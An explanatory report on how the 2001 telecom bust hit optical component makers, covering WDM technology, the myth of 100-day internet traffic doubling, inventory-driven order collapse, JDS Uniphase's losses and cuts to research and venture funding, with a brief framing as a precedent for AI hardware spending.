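# Optical component innovation after the 2001 telecom bust, and what it suggests about AI hardware

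## How fiber-optic links work and how the boom of the late 1990s arose

The telecom bust of 2001 was a collapse in spending on telephone and data networks after several years of heavy borrowing and building. It fell hardest on the makers of optical components, the parts that generate, modulate, amplify, route or detect light in a fiber-optic link. Between 2000 and 2003 these firms lost most of their sales and staff. The bust is a fairly recent precedent for what might happen to AI chips if spending on AI fell sharply, because then, as now, customers were buying a fast-improving technology based on forecasts.

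### From laser to detector

A fiber link carries data as pulses of light. A semiconductor laser at the sending end produces a beam of very nearly one wavelength, and a modulator varies the beam to encode ones and zeros. The light travels down a hair-thin strand of glass to a detector, which turns it back into an electrical signal.

A signal fades as it travels through fiber because the glass absorbs and scatters some of the light. Its pulses also spread out and overlap because different wavelengths travel at slightly different speeds, an effect called chromatic dispersion. In the standard fiber of the 1980s, dispersion was lowest near a wavelength of 1.3 micrometers, but loss was lowest near 1.55. Rod Alferness explains in *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990* that the move to the longer wavelength depended on better components. The distributed feedback laser emitted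 a single frequency, which limited the spreading. Switching such a laser on and off makes its wavelength drift, so at high speeds engineers left the laser running and put a separate modulator in front of it. At the receiving end, more sensitive detectors called avalanche photodiodes picked up weaker signals. Together, these parts made possible the commercial systems of the late 1990s that sent 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second on one wavelength.

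The light still faded as it traveled. The old remedy was a regenerator, a device that detected the weak light, converted it to an electrical signal, cleaned up the pulses and drove a fresh laser with them. Well before the 1990s, engineers had proposed wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), which sends many signals down one fiber at once, each on its own wavelength. But because a regenerator could handle only one signal, every added wavelength needed its own regenerator at every station on the route, and it was cheaper to make a single channel run faster.

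The erbium-doped fiber amplifier was an important advance. David Payne demonstrated the first one in 1987, according to Hecht's *Birth and Growth of the Fiber-Optic Communications Industry*. It is a length of glass fiber containing erbium atoms. A small "pump" laser feeds energy into the erbium, which releases it as more light of the same wavelength when signal light passes through. Erbium happens to amplify best around 1.55 micrometers, the wavelength at which fiber loses the least light.

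A fiber amplifier has a gain of 20 to 30 decibels, which multiplies the signal's power by between 100 and 1,000 and makes up for the loss in 50 to 100 kilometers of fiber. More important, one amplifier boosts all the wavelengths passing through it without mixing them. On a route with five intermediate stations and 16 wavelengths, each direction of traffic needs either 80 regenerators, one per wavelength at each station, or five fiber amplifiers.

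An amplifier does not clean up pulses, so noise and dispersion accumulate from one station to the next, and designers had to manage both. But it works regardless of the data rate on each wavelength. Alferness notes that in a properly designed network, a carrier could later move from 10 gigabits per second to 40 or 100 by changing only the transmitters and receivers at the ends.

WDM created a market for parts that had hardly existed before. A WDM system needs lasers at evenly spaced wavelengths, filters sharp enough to separate them, devices to combine them, pump lasers for the amplifiers, and a way to keep power equal across the band. Each extra wavelength also needs its own laser, modulator and detector. Carriers could now add capacity by buying components instead of digging trenches. Hecht reports estimates of around $2 billion for the world market for cable, transceivers (modules that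 turn electrical signals into light and back) and connectors in 1990, and $7.1 billion for the fiber-optic component market in 1995.

Capacity grew very fast. The first commercial WDM systems of the mid-1990s carried eight wavelengths at 2.5 gigabits per second each, for a total of 20 gigabits per second. In early 1998 Lucent was promising 40 wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second each by the end of the year, which would raise the total twentyfold to 400.

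### The supply chain

The fiber-optic industry had three main kinds of company. Carriers, such as AT&T, WorldCom and Level 3, owned and ran the networks. System vendors, such as Nortel, Lucent and Ciena, built the transmission equipment that carriers bought. Component makers, such as JDS Uniphase and SDL, sold lasers, filters and amplifiers to the system vendors.

The boom moved down this chain. *The most important story of the last 30 years* (Hardy, 2014) describes how new carriers began to build national networks, then dozens of new systems companies appeared to equip them, and then component suppliers sprang up to supply the systems companies. A component maker was therefore two steps away from the traffic that was supposed to justify its factory. Its orders came from system vendors, whose orders came from carriers, and the carriers were guessing how much traffic there would be.

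### Open markets and easy money

The breakup of AT&T's telephone monopoly in 1984 increased competition in American long-distance service. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets, and it required the established local telephone companies to connect newcomers to their networks and lease them parts of those networks. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to the combination of regulatory and technological change. According to the paper, this combination also made forecasts of the industry's future highly uncertain.

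Money was easy to raise because interest rates were low and stock prices were rising. After bidding up internet start-ups, investors looked for the companies that would carry the traffic. Hardy recalls that from 1999 to 2001, even people who knew almost nothing about fiber could get $20 million from a venture capitalist.

These investors based their beliefs about demand largely on a single, widely repeated claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 90 to 100 days.

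### The doubling that had stopped

The claim had briefly been true, or nearly true. The World Wide Web brought millions of new users online in 1995 and 1996, and traffic on American internet backbones (the long-distance links that join local networks) grew about a hundredfold in those two years. Growth then slowed, but people kept repeating the claim.

In the 2002 Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen found the first formal mention of the 100-day doubling in a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi. The paper credited the figure to Michael O'Dell, chief scientist of UUNet, a large backbone provider that belonged to the carrier WorldCom. (Hecht puts the origin a year earlier, in a WorldCom report.) In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* stated the figure as fact in its introduction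 and attributed it to UUNet only some pages later. The news agency AP then attributed the figure to the government. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the Commerce Department's figure and for similar ones from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator.

An early correction came from two AT&T researchers. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1999), which first appeared in October 1998, estimated that traffic had grown only about 100 percent in 1997. The estimate covers the public internet in the United States, although histories of the boom, including Hecht's, sometimes describe it as a finding about AT&T's own internet traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko had to piece it together from scraps of data because carriers released almost none.

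The two researchers began with the public exchange points, where networks hand traffic to each other and where statistics were available. Those points carried about 1,200 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month in December 1997, up from about 500 in mid-1996. The researchers guessed that about half of all backbone traffic never left a single provider's network and that about 40 percent of the rest crossed at private connections. That left 30 percent for the public points, which implied a total of about 4,000 terabytes a month. As a check, they divided the carrier MCI's published traffic by its supposed market share of 20 to 30 percent and got between 2,500 and 3,700 terabytes.

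These numbers are rough, since the guessed shares could easily be off and Odlyzko later said that by "doubling" he meant anything from 70 to 150 percent a year. But the rival claim, that traffic doubled every three months, was far outside that range, because it implies growth by a factor of 16 in one year. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that at this rate traffic would have grown by a factor of almost 17 million between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000, enough to give each of 500 million users about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most of those users had modems that managed 28,000 bits per second at best, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

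A second mistake was to overlook how little of the traffic on long-distance networks came from the internet, even in 1997. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that voice calls accounted for about 40,000 terabytes a month, growing 8 percent a year, and private corporate lines for 3,000 to 5,000, growing 15 to 20 percent. If internet traffic started at 4,000 terabytes a month and doubled in a year, total traffic would rise by roughly 16 percent. A carrier that believed the myth would have expected internet traffic to grow sixteenfold and the total to more than double.

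### Why nobody could check

When AT&T was a monopoly, it published figures on its traffic and capacity because it needed them to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans. Under competition, those figures became trade secrets. Hecht points out in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that each carrier knew its own traffic but not the total or how fast its rivals were growing.

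A carrier whose traffic only doubled in a year had good evidence against the myth of much faster growth. If it believed the myth anyway, it had to conclude that it was losing market share, and the natural response was to build more capacity. Odlyzko saw something like this at the end of 2000, when AT&T's internet unit called him in to explain why his estimates were so far below the tenfold annual growth that its staff had been quoting to customers. AT&T's traffic was then growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling by Odlyzko's figures but shrinking by more than half by the staff's. Many of those present seemed disappointed to learn the truth, partly because a story of lost market share was a good way to get money from the corporation.

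That anecdote comes from Odlyzko's 2010 summary of replies from a mailing list of network operators. Engineers who had worked at large providers since the early 1990s told him they knew by the end of the decade that the claim was false. They could see the traffic that other networks exchanged with theirs, and equipment suppliers told them about deliveries. They kept quiet in public, some out of loyalty to a small profession and some because the myth helped them when they asked for a budget. Senior managers at the internet provider Genuity decided to say nothing because they feared people would suspect the company of losing market share. These are recollections from a decade later by people who chose to answer, so they are better evidence of the motives than of how many people shared them.

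Odlyzko (2010), in another message to the list, took a fairly charitable view of whether WorldCom had deceived anyone. He argued that for most of 1997 to 2001, UUNet's executives were talking about the capacity of their own network, and the press and public thought they meant traffic on the whole internet. WorldCom gave Dreazen much the same defense. That defense does not cover a statement to the Washington Post in September 2000, when UUNet's chief operating officer said that internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years. There was also an innocent reason the claim stayed believable. A shortage of equipment and lines caused part of the 1997 slowdown, and when suppliers caught up in 1997 and 1998, capacity did shoot up for a while.

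### How much the myth explains

James Crowe, the head of Level 3, cited the number to financial analysts in late 2000 as proof that the supply of fiber could not meet demand within the next few years. Dreazen counts more than a dozen companies that relied on it when they built expensive networks. Coffman and Odlyzko add in *Growth of the Internet* that the belief in extreme growth increased research and development, so some of the period's technical progress resulted from the same error.

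Still, it seems unlikely that an accurate forecast would have prevented the glut. Hardy describes eight carriers whose business plans each called for 60 percent of the market, all on the same five routes. Together, those plans required nearly five times the whole market, whatever its size. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that nobody had forced these companies to build so many redundant networks. WDM also let each new cable carry many times more than the planners of the 1980s had imagined. The myth made the overbuilding look safe, but open entry and cheap capital would probably have produced much of it anyway, along with much of the dark fiber (installed fiber with no equipment at its ends) that the boom left behind.

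### The scale of the boom

JDS Uniphase shows how far the boom went among component makers. The company was formed in 1999 by the $6.1 billion merger of JDS Fitel and Uniphase, and its shares rose almost ninefold that year. It used those shares to buy other companies. In November 1999 it agreed to buy Optical Coating Laboratory for $2.8 billion in stock. In January 2000 it announced the purchase of E-Tek Dynamics, a deal worth $17 billion when it closed that June. In July 2000 it offered stock then worth $41 billion for SDL. JDS Uniphase's market value peaked that summer at $181 billion, not long before its sales began to fall. By the time the SDL deal closed in February 2001, the stock offered for it was worth $13.5 billion.

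The industry's main research meeting, the Optical Fiber Communication conference (OFC), went through the same spike. It had begun in the 1970s as a small technical gathering. In March 2000 its opening speaker was George Gilder, a technology author whose stock recommendations had drawn many investors into optics, and on the day of the talk the technology-heavy NASDAQ index crossed 5,000 for the first time. Hecht gives these figures for the conference:

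| Year | Total attendance | Exhibit space (square feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 8,446 | 61,000 |
| 1999 | 10,206 | 83,700 |
| 2000 | 16,934 | 121,300 |
| 2001 | 37,806 | 270,000 |
| 2002 | 32,944 | 320,000 |
| 2003 | 15,023 | not given |

Attendance is a crude measure of an industry, and exhibit space is worse, because companies book it ahead and some 2002 exhibitors had run out of money and never showed up. Registration for the technical sessions is a better measure of research activity. It rose from 3,331 in 1999 to 6,636 in 2000 and 10,888 in 2001. The technical community, or at least the part of it that could get a travel budget, had therefore roughly tripled in two years, and the number of other attendees grew even faster.

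The 2001 meeting was in Anaheim from March 19 to 22. Alcatel reported sending 3 trillion bits per second through 7,380 kilometers of fiber, which is long enough to cross the Atlantic. That was far more capacity than anyone needed that spring. Many of the 970 exhibitors were selling nearly the same product, and a few had stock but no visible product. Most of the audience at a nearby executive forum was still optimistic, but the opening speaker, John Dexheimer, warned that the industry faced a "massive debt hangover" because lenders had put about $250 billion into new fiber routes and the loans looked shaky.

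## How a slowdown in network building became a collapse in component orders

Internet traffic kept growing throughout the bust. John Lively, who directed component research at the market-research firm RHK, put its growth at 100 percent a year while component sales were falling by about a third (*Component manufacturers must reassess their priorities*, 2001). JDS Uniphase, the largest component maker, wrote in its annual report to the American securities regulator, *Form 10-K* (2002), that demand for bandwidth was still rising, but more slowly than carriers had built networks.

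Orders collapsed anyway because carriers buy only enough equipment to handle the traffic growth they expect beyond their existing spare capacity, rather than buying in proportion to their total traffic.

### Why orders can fall while traffic grows

A carrier that is using all 100 units of its capacity might expect its need to double within a year and order another 100 units. If its need grows by only 50 percent, to 150, it has 50 units idle. If it then expects another 50 percent growth, it will need 225 units the following year. It already has 200, so it orders 25. Its orders have fallen by 75 percent even though its traffic grew by half.

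How much a carrier orders depends heavily on its new forecast. A carrier that expected traffic to grow by only a third would need 200 units and order nothing. One that still expected traffic to double would expect to need 300 and order 100, the same as before. So orders fall when carriers lower their forecasts, which can be long after traffic first falls short of them. That fits the timing of the bust. Traffic growth had slowed by 1997, but component sales held up until early 2001.

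The example does not explain why the slump lasted so long. An error of this size produces one bad year, but component sales fell from early 2001 until the middle of 2003. If the need grows to 225 units as forecast, the carrier has no spare capacity left, and another 50 percent of growth would require 112.5 new units, more than it ordered in the boom.

Component orders collapsed partly because carriers had overestimated demand by more than it first appeared. The new carriers promised investors the lowest cost per bit, but Lively points out that their calculations assumed full equipment, such as a 40-channel WDM system with traffic on all 40 channels. Some carriers built whole networks before they had customers. A carrier using ten of its 40 channels would not need another system until its traffic had quadrupled, which would take two years even if traffic doubled every year.

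### Inventories

System vendors had been ordering twice the components they needed and building up safety stocks. In Lightwave's *2003 promises higher component revenues* (2003), Peter Farmer of the research firm Strategies Unlimited explained that a missing $20 part could hold up the shipment of a multimillion-dollar system.

Fears of component shortages were justified. System vendors had moved new parts, such as high-power pump lasers, out of the laboratory ahead of schedule, and component makers put them into production with processes that yielded few good units. In late 1999, according to Lively, one major system vendor stopped giving its suppliers forecasts. Its chief executive told them to quadruple their capacity within 12 months and hold more stock, or lose the business. Component makers also demanded large orders and volume agreements, which sometimes committed customers to more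 than their known demand.

Suppose the vendor in the example buys components for 130 units while it builds the carrier's first 100, and keeps the other 30 sets in stock. The next year the carrier orders 25 units, and the vendor builds them all from stock without buying any components. Orders to the component maker have fallen by 100 percent, although the carrier's orders have fallen by only 75 percent.

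RHK estimated in spring 2001 that the industry held $1.8 billion of excess components, about a quarter of the previous year's sales. Over the next two quarters, companies wrote off more than $2.9 billion of components and transmission equipment. Jeff Montgomery of ElectroniCast, another research firm, reported in Lightwave's *Gradual component growth to accelerate through 2006* (2003) that orders for long-haul components fell as much as 65 to 75 percent in 2001 and another 15 to 20 percent in the first half of 2002. For 18 to 24 months, manufacturers built most long-haul equipment from parts they already had.

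The inventories also delayed the recovery for companies further up the supply chain from the carriers. System vendors used up their inventories first, followed by subsystem makers, component makers, and finally the firms that supplied component makers with parts and tools. Parts for metropolitan and office networks, where there had been less of a race to build, went through a much milder cycle.

### Credit, bankruptcies and prices

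Some system vendors, including Lucent and Nortel, had lent carriers the money to buy their equipment, a practice called vendor financing. During the boom, these loans added orders from carriers that could not have paid from their own revenue. When a borrower failed, the vendor lost both the loan and the customer, and had less money to lend to other carriers.

Most of the carriers' money came from bond investors. Lively counts $200 billion in bonds that financed the new long-distance networks. The carriers owed interest on that debt whether or not the channels filled. When 360networks went bankrupt in 2001, investors began to worry about every carrier's cash, and carriers competed to announce the largest spending cuts. Global Crossing and WorldCom failed in 2002. Even healthy carriers had little reason to build, because so many networks were selling spare capacity that the price of bandwidth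 had collapsed.

Bankruptcies also put pressure on component prices. According to JDS Uniphase, each failure left system vendors with fewer customers, the surviving carriers could bargain harder, and the vendors then sought lower prices from their own suppliers. Component prices normally fall every year, but they had held steady or risen during the shortages of 1999 and 2000. Some then fell by more than 20 percent a year. In the example, a 20 percent price cut on top of a 75 percent fall in units would reduce revenue by 80 percent.

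The losses grew at each step away from the carrier. Farmer compared component makers to the last player in a game of crack-the-whip. Noam (2006) writes that capital investment by telecom network companies dropped by half. Sales of optical transmission systems fell 29 percent in 2001 and 53 percent in 2002, according to Light Reading's *KMI* (2003), which left them at about a third of their 2000 level. Component shipments in 2002 were less than a fifth of their 2000 level, by Farmer's estimate. These figures come from different analysts, and Noam's covers all kinds of telecom investment, so the exact ratios mean little. But inventories and price cuts would be expected to produce the same ranking.

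### JDS Uniphase

JDS Uniphase's sales rose from $87.1 million in the quarter ending in June 1999 to $925.1 million in the quarter ending in December 2000. They stayed near that peak in the first quarter of 2001, then fell by $319 million, or roughly a third, in the second. By the quarter ending in June 2002 they were about $222 million.

Acquisitions account for much of the rise in JDS Uniphase's sales and make the fall look smaller than it was. E-Tek and SDL contributed $804.1 million of the $3.2 billion in sales for the fiscal year that ended in June 2001. JDS Uniphase acquired SDL in February 2001, so the later figures include SDL's sales but the December peak does not. The $222 million also includes about $21 million that customers paid to cancel orders, according to Lightwave's *JDS Uniphase sales down 63%* (2002).

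The company's second business, which made thin optical coatings for displays and anti-counterfeiting inks, held up well. JDS Uniphase (2003) reported that communications products brought in $135.2 million of the June 2002 figure. A year later they brought in $75.6 million out of $160.6 million, so the largest maker of optical components was earning more than half of its revenue from coatings. In the boom year, businesses outside telecom had provided 12 percent of sales. If that share also held in the peak quarter, the company's communications sales fell by roughly 90 percent in two and a half years.

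Firm orders for delivery within 12 months fell just as fast, from $677.0 million in June 2001 to $178.7 million in June 2002, and customers could cancel even these orders.

In April 2001 the company began its Global Realignment Program. Its staff fell from 28,677 in March 2001 to 9,222 in June 2002, and a year later to about 5,500. It closed 25 sites or scheduled them for closure, 14 in North America, eight in Europe and three in the Asia-Pacific region. It also moved manufacturing of many established products to Shenzhen, China. Research spending fell too, but more slowly than sales.

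These closures and moves covered about 3.3 million square feet of factories, laboratories and offices. The company had disposed of only 0.8 million of that by June 2002. It could not find buyers for its buildings in Plymouth and Taipei, and it expected some leases to run for years.

### Goodwill and productive capacity

JDS Uniphase is best known for the size of its losses, which came to $56.1 billion in fiscal 2001 alone. Most of that was goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the assets the buyer can identify, such as buildings, patents and inventory. Accounting rules required JDS Uniphase to value the shares it paid with at their price on the day it announced each deal. It therefore recorded its purchase of SDL at close to the boom-time price, about three times what the shares were worth when the deal closed.

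It then had to write the goodwill down by $49.7 billion in fiscal 2001 and $4.4 billion in fiscal 2002. The write-downs lowered the recorded value of acquisitions the company had paid for with shares, which had since lost most of their value. They did not eliminate any laser factories.

The company lost far less on buildings and equipment. It wrote down property, plant and equipment by $10 million in the first year and $376 million in the second. Its restructuring program added about $274 million for buildings and equipment it took out of use, and about $171 million for others whose expected life it shortened. These losses total around $830 million, less than 2 percent of the goodwill loss.

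Even that figure is a poor measure of lost capacity. It overstates the loss in part, since the company later put back into service equipment with a book value of $27.7 million that it had already written off, partly because demand for some products was higher than expected. In fiscal 2002 it also used up previously written-down components that had cost $77.4 million. But the figure also leaves out some losses, because accounts do not record the loss of a trained production team. A production line that moves to another site must also pass each customer's qualification tests again before it can ship in volume, and this can take long enough for the customer to drop the product.

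### Market revenue from 2000 to 2007

Research firms' estimates of the whole market for the same year differ by more than a factor of two because the firms counted different products. For 2000, RHK gave $6.85 billion and ElectroniCast $15.8 billion. Strategies Unlimited gave $9.1 billion, as reported in Compound Semiconductor's *Optical components market set for growth in 2003*. Comparing one firm's peak with another's trough therefore misstates the decline. ElectroniCast's figure for 2000 and RHK's for 2003 would imply a fall of 88 percent, while RHK's own figures show a fall of 71 percent.

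The longest run of figures comes from RHK, later Ovum RHK. It counted revenue of $469 million in the second quarter of 2003 and $509 million in the third, according to Lightwave's *Optical components market on course for growth, say RHK analysts* (2004). In *Optical components* (2006), a report from that year's European optical communications conference, the firm's analyst Daryl Inniss put the market at $3.4 billion a year, growing by 20 percent. Lightwave's *Optical component sales top $1 billion for the second sequential quarter* (2008) gives revenue for 2007 as just over $4.0 billion, up 4 percent.

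| Period | Revenue | Source | Products counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $6.85 billion | Lively | Components in fiber-optic networks |
| 2001 | $4.5 to $4.8 billion (forecast late that year) | Lively | Same |
| Mid-2003 | $2.0 billion a year (two quarters, doubled) | Lightwave | Global component market, including data communications |
| 2006 | $3.4 billion a year | *Optical components* | Modules and separate components for wide-area, data and access networks |
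| 2007 | Just over $4.0 billion | Lightwave | Optical component market overall |

RHK may have defined the market more narrowly in 2000 than its successor did in 2006, in which case the real recovery was weaker than it looks. The 2006 figure also seems low. The 2007 figure and its 4 percent growth imply about $3.85 billion for 2006, so Inniss was probably quoting an earlier 12 months. Either way, revenue was still more than 40 percent below its peak seven years later.

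The number of parts sold must have recovered further than revenue, because prices had fallen. Inniss said in 2006 that every supplier was either at full capacity or limited by how fast it could expand, and that expanding took six to nine months. Component makers were slow to invest because "they remember the past." The industry was therefore short of capacity at about half its peak revenue, which suggests that in 2001 and 2002 it gave up some factories and teams that it later needed.

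### The recovery that forecasters expected

RHK's forecasts changed quickly during 2001. In February the firm expected sales of components for land-based WDM networks to grow from $5 billion in 2000 to nearly $24 billion in 2004 (Lightwave, *Terrestrial DWDM optical-component market to reach $24 billion by 2004*, 2001). In May it expected sales to fall about 10 percent in 2001 and grow again in 2002 (Lively, *The evolving market for optical components*, 2001). In June it cut the 2004 forecast to nearly $14 billion (Lightwave, *Terrestrial DWDM optical components market to decline in 2001*, 2001). Even to reach this lower figure, sales would have had to grow about 46 percent a year from 2001.

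By the middle of 2003, sales in the entire component market, including this segment, were running at about $2 billion a year. In 2007 the whole market was still only a sixth of the size RHK had once forecast this segment alone would reach in 2004.

In June 2001, Lively blamed the decline mainly on system vendors that had bought too much in 2000, and expected them to use up the excess within the year. If that had been the only problem, sales would have recovered as they do in the example. But the forecast left out the carriers, which were also cutting and had debts to service and empty channels to fill. Later that year, Lively took this into account and predicted that the market would shrink by 30 to 35 percent in 2001 and again in 2002, then grow in 2003. Growth did return in 2003, but by then sales had fallen much further than he had predicted.

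In October 2001, the consulting firm Bain & Company published *Déjà view*, which compared optical components with semiconductors in the recession of 1974 and 1975, after which strong underlying demand restored growth. It suggested that the optical industry could soon regain momentum too, but gave no figures for the optical market. Bain was right that demand for bandwidth would keep rising, but the optical slump was deeper. The order backlog at Fairchild, a leading chipmaker, fell by almost 40 percent between 1973 and 1974, while JDS Uniphase's fell by 74 percent in a year. Chipmakers were also finding new customers in consumer and industrial markets, whereas most component makers still depended on the same indebted carriers. Bain also expected the slump to weed out weaker firms, but Inniss still thought in 2006 that there were too many of them.

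### The dispute over the word "bubble"

Many people in the industry called the boom a bubble. Farmer described the slump as a correction to "unsupportable levels of investment" throughout the supply chain between 1998 and 2000. He rejected explanations based on the wider economy, the September 11 attacks, the fraud at WorldCom, or too much or too little regulation.

Couper and colleagues, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, dispute this kind of account. They argue that the boom and the bust make sense only in light of the changes in technology and regulation that had made forecasts so uncertain. On this view, carriers had no good precedent for a market with both WDM and open competition, so an investment that turned out badly may have been reasonable when they made it.

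RHK's forecasts give this view some support. The firm's business was tracking the component market, and it had no network of its own to finance, yet in February 2001 it expected sales to more than quadruple. The dates fit this view less well. Gasman (2005), in a report for the libertarian Cato Institute, places the start of the equipment boom in the mid-1990s, before the Telecommunications Act passed and earlier than the 1997 date that Couper and colleagues give. Regulation could still have been a cause, because companies could already anticipate deregulation by then.

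Noam offers a third possibility, that telecom is becoming a chronically volatile industry in which booms and busts are normal. A small decline in 2007 fits this view because no mania preceded it. Les reported in *Optical Components Market Sees Decline, Some Gains* that component revenue fell 4 percent from the first quarter to the second, partly because equipment vendors were reducing their inventories again. But a 4 percent dip is weak evidence about what caused a fall of more than 70 percent.

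The arithmetic of component orders in the example holds whether the carrier's first forecast was foolish or merely wrong. The accounts differ on whether anyone could have known better. Uncertainty seems an incomplete excuse, because it can explain why a carrier misjudged the size of the market but not why investors financed eight carriers whose plans could not all have succeeded at any level of traffic.

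## What happened to research spending and venture funding

Research and development (R&D) intensity, the share of sales that a company spends on R&D, is misleading on its own in a bust because it rises whenever a company cuts R&D more slowly than its sales fall. JDS Uniphase spent $325.9 million on R&D, or 10 percent of its sales, in the fiscal year that ended in June 2001. The next year it cut R&D by 22 percent, to $254.8 million, but its intensity rose to 23 percent because its sales fell much faster. Keeping the budget at its 2001 level would have required 30 percent of sales in fiscal 2002 and 48 percent in fiscal 2003.

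Company budgets like this one paid mostly for product development. Venture capital funded start-ups, and a few large laboratories did research that wasn't aimed at a particular product. Funding for all three shrank, but at different speeds and partly for different reasons.

### Product development

Corning, which made optical fiber and components as well as glass for flat screens, went through a milder version of the same cycle. Its figures cover the whole company, and its fiscal year ends in December rather than June.

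| Fiscal year | JDS Uniphase R&D | Share of sales | Corning R&D | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $113.4 million | 7.9% | $531 million | 7.7% |
| 2001 | $325.9 million | 10.1% | $622 million | 10.3% |
| 2002 | $254.8 million | 23.2% | $483 million | 15.3% |
| 2003 | $153.7 million | 22.7% | $344 million | 11.1% |
| 2004 | $99.5 million | 15.6% | $355 million | 9.2% |
| 2005 | $93.7 million | 13.2% | – | – |

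JDS Uniphase's R&D intensity jumped in 2002 because its sales fell by 66 percent, and presumably also because many of the researchers who left drew pay for part of the year. The company cut its R&D staff by 47 percent that year, from 2,350 to 1,240, nearly as much as the 54 percent drop in its whole workforce. Researchers' share of employees therefore rose only from 12 to 13 percent.

The company made its deepest research cuts after the worst of the sales decline. It cut the research budget by 40 percent in fiscal 2003 and by another 35 percent in fiscal 2004, a year when sales fell by only 6 percent. It cut R&D slightly more in fiscal 2005, even though sales grew by 12 percent. By then it had 532 researchers, less than a quarter as many as in 2001.

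Reserves from the boom made this delay possible. In fiscal 2002 the company's cost of sales exceeded its sales by $72.9 million, so sales left no money for research. But it had started that year with $1.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, part of it from a well-timed sale of 41 million Nortel shares for $659.2 million. Its R&D budget did not fall below its gross profit (sales minus the cost of making the products) until fiscal 2004.

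As with JDS Uniphase's sales, acquisitions make the decline in its research budget look smaller than it was. The 2000 figure excludes research at E-Tek and SDL, which the company had not yet absorbed, and at IBM's transceiver business, which it bought in December 2001. The 2005 figure includes what remained of all three.

JDS Uniphase also dropped some development programs, merged others that overlapped, and put more money into transceivers and waveguide devices, which guide light through channels on a chip. Several of its new products in fiscal 2002 were meant to lower costs rather than increase speeds. One was a pump laser that needed no cooling, so it had fewer parts and used less power. In 2005 the company was diverting resources from new products to deal with late deliveries and quality problems, some of which came from moving its production lines.

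Corning's R&D spending fell by 45 percent between 2001 and 2003. In 2002 the company closed and merged research sites and wrote down its photonics business, which made optical components, by $269 million, including $90 million for patents. It left that business altogether in 2003. Its total R&D budget grew slightly in 2004, but optics research continued to decline because the company moved money from telecom projects to display glass, where sales had risen by 87 percent in a year.

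R&D intensity can also mislead in a recovery, because an unchanged budget is a smaller share of larger sales. Ovum, RHK's successor, found that component makers' R&D intensity fell by almost half between 2005 and 2009. Sales growth could explain some of this, but sales would have had to almost double to explain all of it, and they grew only slightly in 2007. Component makers probably spent fewer dollars on research in 2009 than in 2005.

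### Venture capital

R&D intensity means little for a start-up, which may have no sales. Its research depends on whether investors will fund it for another year. According to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), venture funding for telecom companies peaked at nearly $5 billion in the second quarter of 2000. Two years later it had fallen almost 90 percent, to about $560 million a quarter, and it stayed near that level into 2006.

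These figures don't measure optical research alone, because they cover every kind of telecom start-up, including wireless and software, and the money also paid for salespeople and factories. But funding in the peak quarter was about 15 times JDS Uniphase's R&D budget for all of fiscal 2001, so even a small share of it would have paid for a lot of laboratory work. Start-ups that had raised money in 2000 could keep spending it for a while, so their research probably fell later than their funding.

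Venture investors usually get their money back when a start-up sells shares to the public or when a larger company buys it. The bust closed off much of the second route. When one company buys another, it records a value for the acquired company's unfinished research. JDS Uniphase recorded $360.7 million of this research in fiscal 2000, more than three times its own R&D spending, and $393.2 million in fiscal 2001, but only $25.3 million in fiscal 2002. The earlier amounts reflect boom-time prices, and much of the research came from established companies such as SDL rather than from start-ups. But JDS Uniphase had paid for its largest purchases with its own shares, which fell from a high of about $136 in mid-2000 to less than $3 in mid-2002.

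Established companies also held small stakes in start-ups. In late 2002 Corning decided to sell its holdings in a number of private telecom companies and wrote them down by $107 million. In 2003 it received $4 million in cash for the investments it sold. JDS Uniphase reported that several private companies it had invested in had gone out of business. It kept at least some of the start-up work going by paying $45.4 million in April 2002 for the rest of Scion, a waveguide company in which it already owned about 6 percent.

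The National Research Council considers venture capital a source of money for development, not research. A venture fund typically lasts five to seven years, while a major advance in telecom can take a decade or more. A fund raised in 2000 had to pay its investors back between 2005 and 2007, when revenue from optical components was still far below its peak. On this view, the venture collapse deprived the industry of products it already knew how to design, but did little harm to the supply of new ideas. The distinction between research and development seems too sharp for optical components, because turning a laboratory laser into one that a factory can make by the thousand often means solving new problems.

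### Bell Labs and AT&T Labs

For most of the twentieth century, American telephone customers paid for long-term telecom research through their bills. The Bell System, AT&T's regulated monopoly, charged its local telephone companies a fee based on their revenue from telephone service. State regulators approved the fee, which supported Bell Laboratories for almost six decades. Researchers there invented the transistor, developed information theory, and did much of the early work on lasers and fiber-optic communication.

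The breakup of the monopoly in 1984 ended the fee. AT&T kept most of Bell Labs, and the local companies set up a joint laboratory called Bellcore, which they later sold. At the end of 1995 AT&T decided to split again and turned its equipment business into Lucent. Lucent took the Bell Labs name and most of the researchers, while about a quarter stayed with AT&T and formed AT&T Labs.

AT&T cut its support for research from nearly $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004. The National Research Council attributes the cut to a steep fall in AT&T's revenue from traditional telephone service. The fiber glut contributed to that fall by lowering the price of long-distance capacity, but mobile phones and e-mail also contributed by replacing landline calls, so some of the cut would probably have happened without a bust.

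Lucent kept spending about 1 percent of its revenue on Bell Labs, which also received some funding from government contracts. The National Research Council suggests that this might be the best practice for a large equipment vendor. But with a fixed percentage, if revenue fell by half, the company's contribution to research would also fall by half. JDS Uniphase let its research spending rise as a share of revenue, which softened the first year of the bust for its developers.

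### The argument against relying on vendors

The National Research Council argues that research funding became less stable when equipment vendors, rather than telephone customers, began paying for it. Vendors' income comes from carriers' capital spending, which carriers set according to how fast their revenue is changing. That spending can therefore swing widely even when revenue is fairly steady, much as component orders collapsed while traffic was growing. The bust hit laboratories that depended on equipment sales harder than it would have if they had been funded by a fee on phone bills, which would have fallen only as fast as the bills did.

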